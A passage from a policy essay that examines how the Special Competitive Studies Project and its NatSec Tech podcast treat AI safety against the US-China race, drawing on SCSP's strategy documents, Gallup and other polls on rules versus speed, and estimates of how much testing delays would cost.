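The argument is weaker as a reason to skip a particular safety rule. SCSP describes defeat as the result of many losses over many years, in biotechnology, networks, energy and manufacturing as well as AI. It calls American leadership in AI "necessary but insufficient", and it describes China as deeply flawed, with a property crisis and a shrinking population. Delaying one model by a few months would not bring about that defeat. An AI system that nobody could control would also be dangerous whichever country built it, as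 Schmidt argued the following year.

### The place of safety in SCSP's strategy

SCSP acknowledges AI's dangers. It warns that programmable biology could lower the barriers to making bioweapons, and proposes a national programme called Medshield to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines. It wants AI regulated sector by sector, with regulators concentrating on uses that are highly consequential for society and leaving most others alone. It also wants government to make adversarial testing and similar tools available to all innovators.

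The strategy also plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as a model with general abilities in virtually all tasks. SCSP proposes a national task force to work out what reaching AGI would require, prepare the country for its effects, recommend policies to govern it and guard against misuse, and coordinate with allies.

But SCSP argues that because rivals hope to reach AGI first, it is "imperative that the AGI narrative does not predominantly focus on the risks". This recommendation about public discussion may help explain why SCSP so rarely highlights the risks in its descriptions of the podcast, though nothing shows that SCSP applied it to the show.

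SCSP warns more bluntly in a footnote that AI agents made by different developers might interact in unstable ways, and it accepts that the consequences "could be catastrophic". It expected developers' terms of service and licences to prohibit such interactions, at least at first. This is a weak safeguard, because contract terms bind only the people who accept them and a developer has to notice a breach before it can act.

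The strategy also cites the Manhattan Project as an example of what the country can do when it mobilises. Schmidt and Bajraktari signed its dedication. Ten months later, Schmidt co-wrote the paper warning against running the AI race like the Manhattan Project. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since SCSP also cites the Space Race, the internet and the Covid-19 vaccines, and its point is about organising a national effort. But a listener who heard only episode 46 could reasonably have thought that SCSP's chair favoured a race.

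### Open models and the states

The trade-off is sharpest for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. SCSP says these models help start-ups and universities, and counts them as an American advantage. But it also says that once a developer has released the weights, it can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. SCSP concludes that the government should find a way to govern open models, but warns that too much regulation would handicap the United States against rivals that accept no such limits.

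Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter *Interconnected*, discussed open source with Meserve in December 2024. The one-sentence description of NatSec Tech's *Episode 65* (2024) mentions the role of open source in the global AI race, but not whether Xu weighed openness against the risk of misuse.

In an interview with Lawfare, Xu estimated that China was a year to a year and a half behind the best American models, and said the gap kept shifting. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese, and they were only months behind the leading American systems. This weakens the case for restricting American open models, except for the most capable ones, which have no Chinese equivalent yet. If the others were restricted, someone who wanted to misuse one could download a Chinese equivalent instead, so American developers would lose customers and little harm would be prevented.

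Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, the former governors of Rhode Island and Indiana, made a version of the competitiveness argument for the states in episode 99, released on 1 April 2026. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project, they favoured retraining programmes that states judge by results, more employer involvement, and better digital infrastructure, and they wanted states to become "AI-ready" instead of trying to restrict the technology.

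Raimondo's argument is mostly about jobs. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, she rejects both slowing AI development and a universal basic income as answers to job losses. She may well be right about slowing development, since a state that held back AI to protect its clerks would probably see the work move elsewhere. But that reasoning doesn't settle whether a state should require tests of a chatbot for teenagers, which it can do while retraining workers. Raimondo can hardly object to testing in general, since the government's AI Safety Institute began while she was commerce secretary.

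Raimondo and Holcomb have since started RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. In June 2026, Chalfant reported in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* that its backers include the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic. AI developers have a direct interest in states preparing for AI without restricting it, though Bank of America, another backer, has a less direct interest.

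### What Americans told Gallup

SCSP commissioned a Gallup poll on these questions, and Meserve discussed it in October 2025 with Justin Lall of Gallup and Rama Elluru of SCSP. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults online in April and May 2025, according to *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025).

Gallup asked people whether the government's priority should be to "maintain" rules that protect safety and data security, even if AI progresses more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing the rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed and 11 per cent were unsure. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

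In the survey, 79 per cent also called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 per cent wanted that lead and preferred the rules to speed. So most Americans either see no conflict between the lead and the rules or would accept some loss of speed.

The wording probably raised support for the rules. "Maintain" implies that the rules already exist, and people tend to dislike losing a protection they think they have. Data security is popular in its own right, so some respondents may have been thinking of their bank details. The question also left out China and the length of the delay. SCSP's sponsorship is less of a concern, because SCSP campaigns for American leadership and had little reason to tilt the question against speed.

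The Change Research poll *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* offered voters a similar choice in different words, as did a poll that Balara (2025) reported for Fox News.

| Poll | Choice for caution | Choice for speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules for safety and fairness, even if innovation slows | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk rises | 62% to 20% |
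| Vigers and Lall, April–May 2025 | Maintain rules for safety and data security, even if development slows | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the United States | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |

Respondents favour caution each time, even when the question mentions China. The margin is smallest when the question offers "strict" rules, which suggests that some of the 80 per cent want only modest ones. Vigers and Lall note that they did not ask which rules people had in mind.

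One result from the SCSP poll suggests that rivalry could change some minds. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that support for developing autonomous weapons that use AI was 39 per cent, but rose to 53 per cent when people were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. None of the three questions on caution asked people to suppose that China had already taken the lead. If they had, support for safety rules might have been lower.

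The poll is clearer on who should test AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall found that 72 per cent of respondents wanted independent experts to do it, 48 per cent wanted the government to, and 37 per cent wanted each company to test its own (respondents could evidently choose more than one). Developers now do most of this testing themselves, the least popular of these options.

### Whether safety rules cost the United States its lead

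A poll can show that voters would tolerate slower progress, but most respondents have no way of knowing how much slower it would be or whether China would use the time to catch up.

If a developer held back a model for two months of tests, the delay would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead that Xu estimated. If the lead were only a few months, the same delay could use up half of it or more. The actual loss would be smaller than these fractions, because engineers can train the next model while testers examine the current one. The tests would delay customers more than research. A rule that stopped companies from training a model at all would use up far more of the lead.

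SCSP's account of past defeats also gives little support to the idea that safety rules make countries lose technology races. SCSP says the United States has fallen behind in 5G networks, electric vehicle batteries, hypersonic missiles and commercial drones, and it blames most of these losses on a lack of resources, organisation and active policy. AI could turn out differently, but these cases are not enough evidence that safety rules would be decisive.

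Supporters of safety rules often reply that the rules help the country compete, because people will not adopt a technology they don't trust. SCSP makes a mild version of this argument when it recommends basic standards of privacy and cybersecurity to build trust. Some of the poll's results fit this argument. Only 31 per cent of Americans trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 46 per cent of those who used it. This could mean that trust leads people to use AI, or that using AI leads people to trust it.

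Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a follow-up survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that use of AI had risen significantly in a year while trust stayed low and largely unchanged. That is a reason to doubt that trust has to come before use, since millions of people evidently use AI without much trusting it. Trust may matter more to hospitals, courts and armed forces, which have to answer for a system's mistakes, but a survey of individuals doesn't test that.

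Safety rules therefore need a better defence than their effect on adoption. If the only reason to test models were to build trust, there would be no reason to test them once people adopted AI anyway, however dangerous the models were. The stronger reason is that tests might prevent serious harm. That benefit has to be weighed against how much of the lead is lost to testing, and a two-month delay seems worth accepting for the most dangerous abilities.

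### Meserve's questions

The descriptions of these four episodes don't include Meserve's questions, so only the recordings would show whether she asks about safety for its own sake or presses her guests on the trade-off.

SCSP does ask some questions of its own in the episode descriptions. The description of NatSec Tech's *Episode 87*, on the Gallup poll, opens with "How does the American public really feel about artificial intelligence?" It mentions findings on the economy, national security and daily life, but not that 80 per cent of respondents preferred safety rules to speed. The guests probably discussed that result, since Lall had co-written Gallup's article on it.

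A question about public feeling leads easily to trust, and then to adoption. A question about safety for its own sake would be whether developers' tests are good enough to catch a dangerous model. Meserve could easily have used the poll to raise this by asking Elluru whether SCSP would support compulsory tests by independent experts.

The Special Competitive Studies Project can be sceptical about speed in military procurement. In its description of episode 102, on drones, it asks whether the Pentagon can counter a changing threat, "or are we just buying the wrong things faster?" That question would also suit an interview about frontier models.
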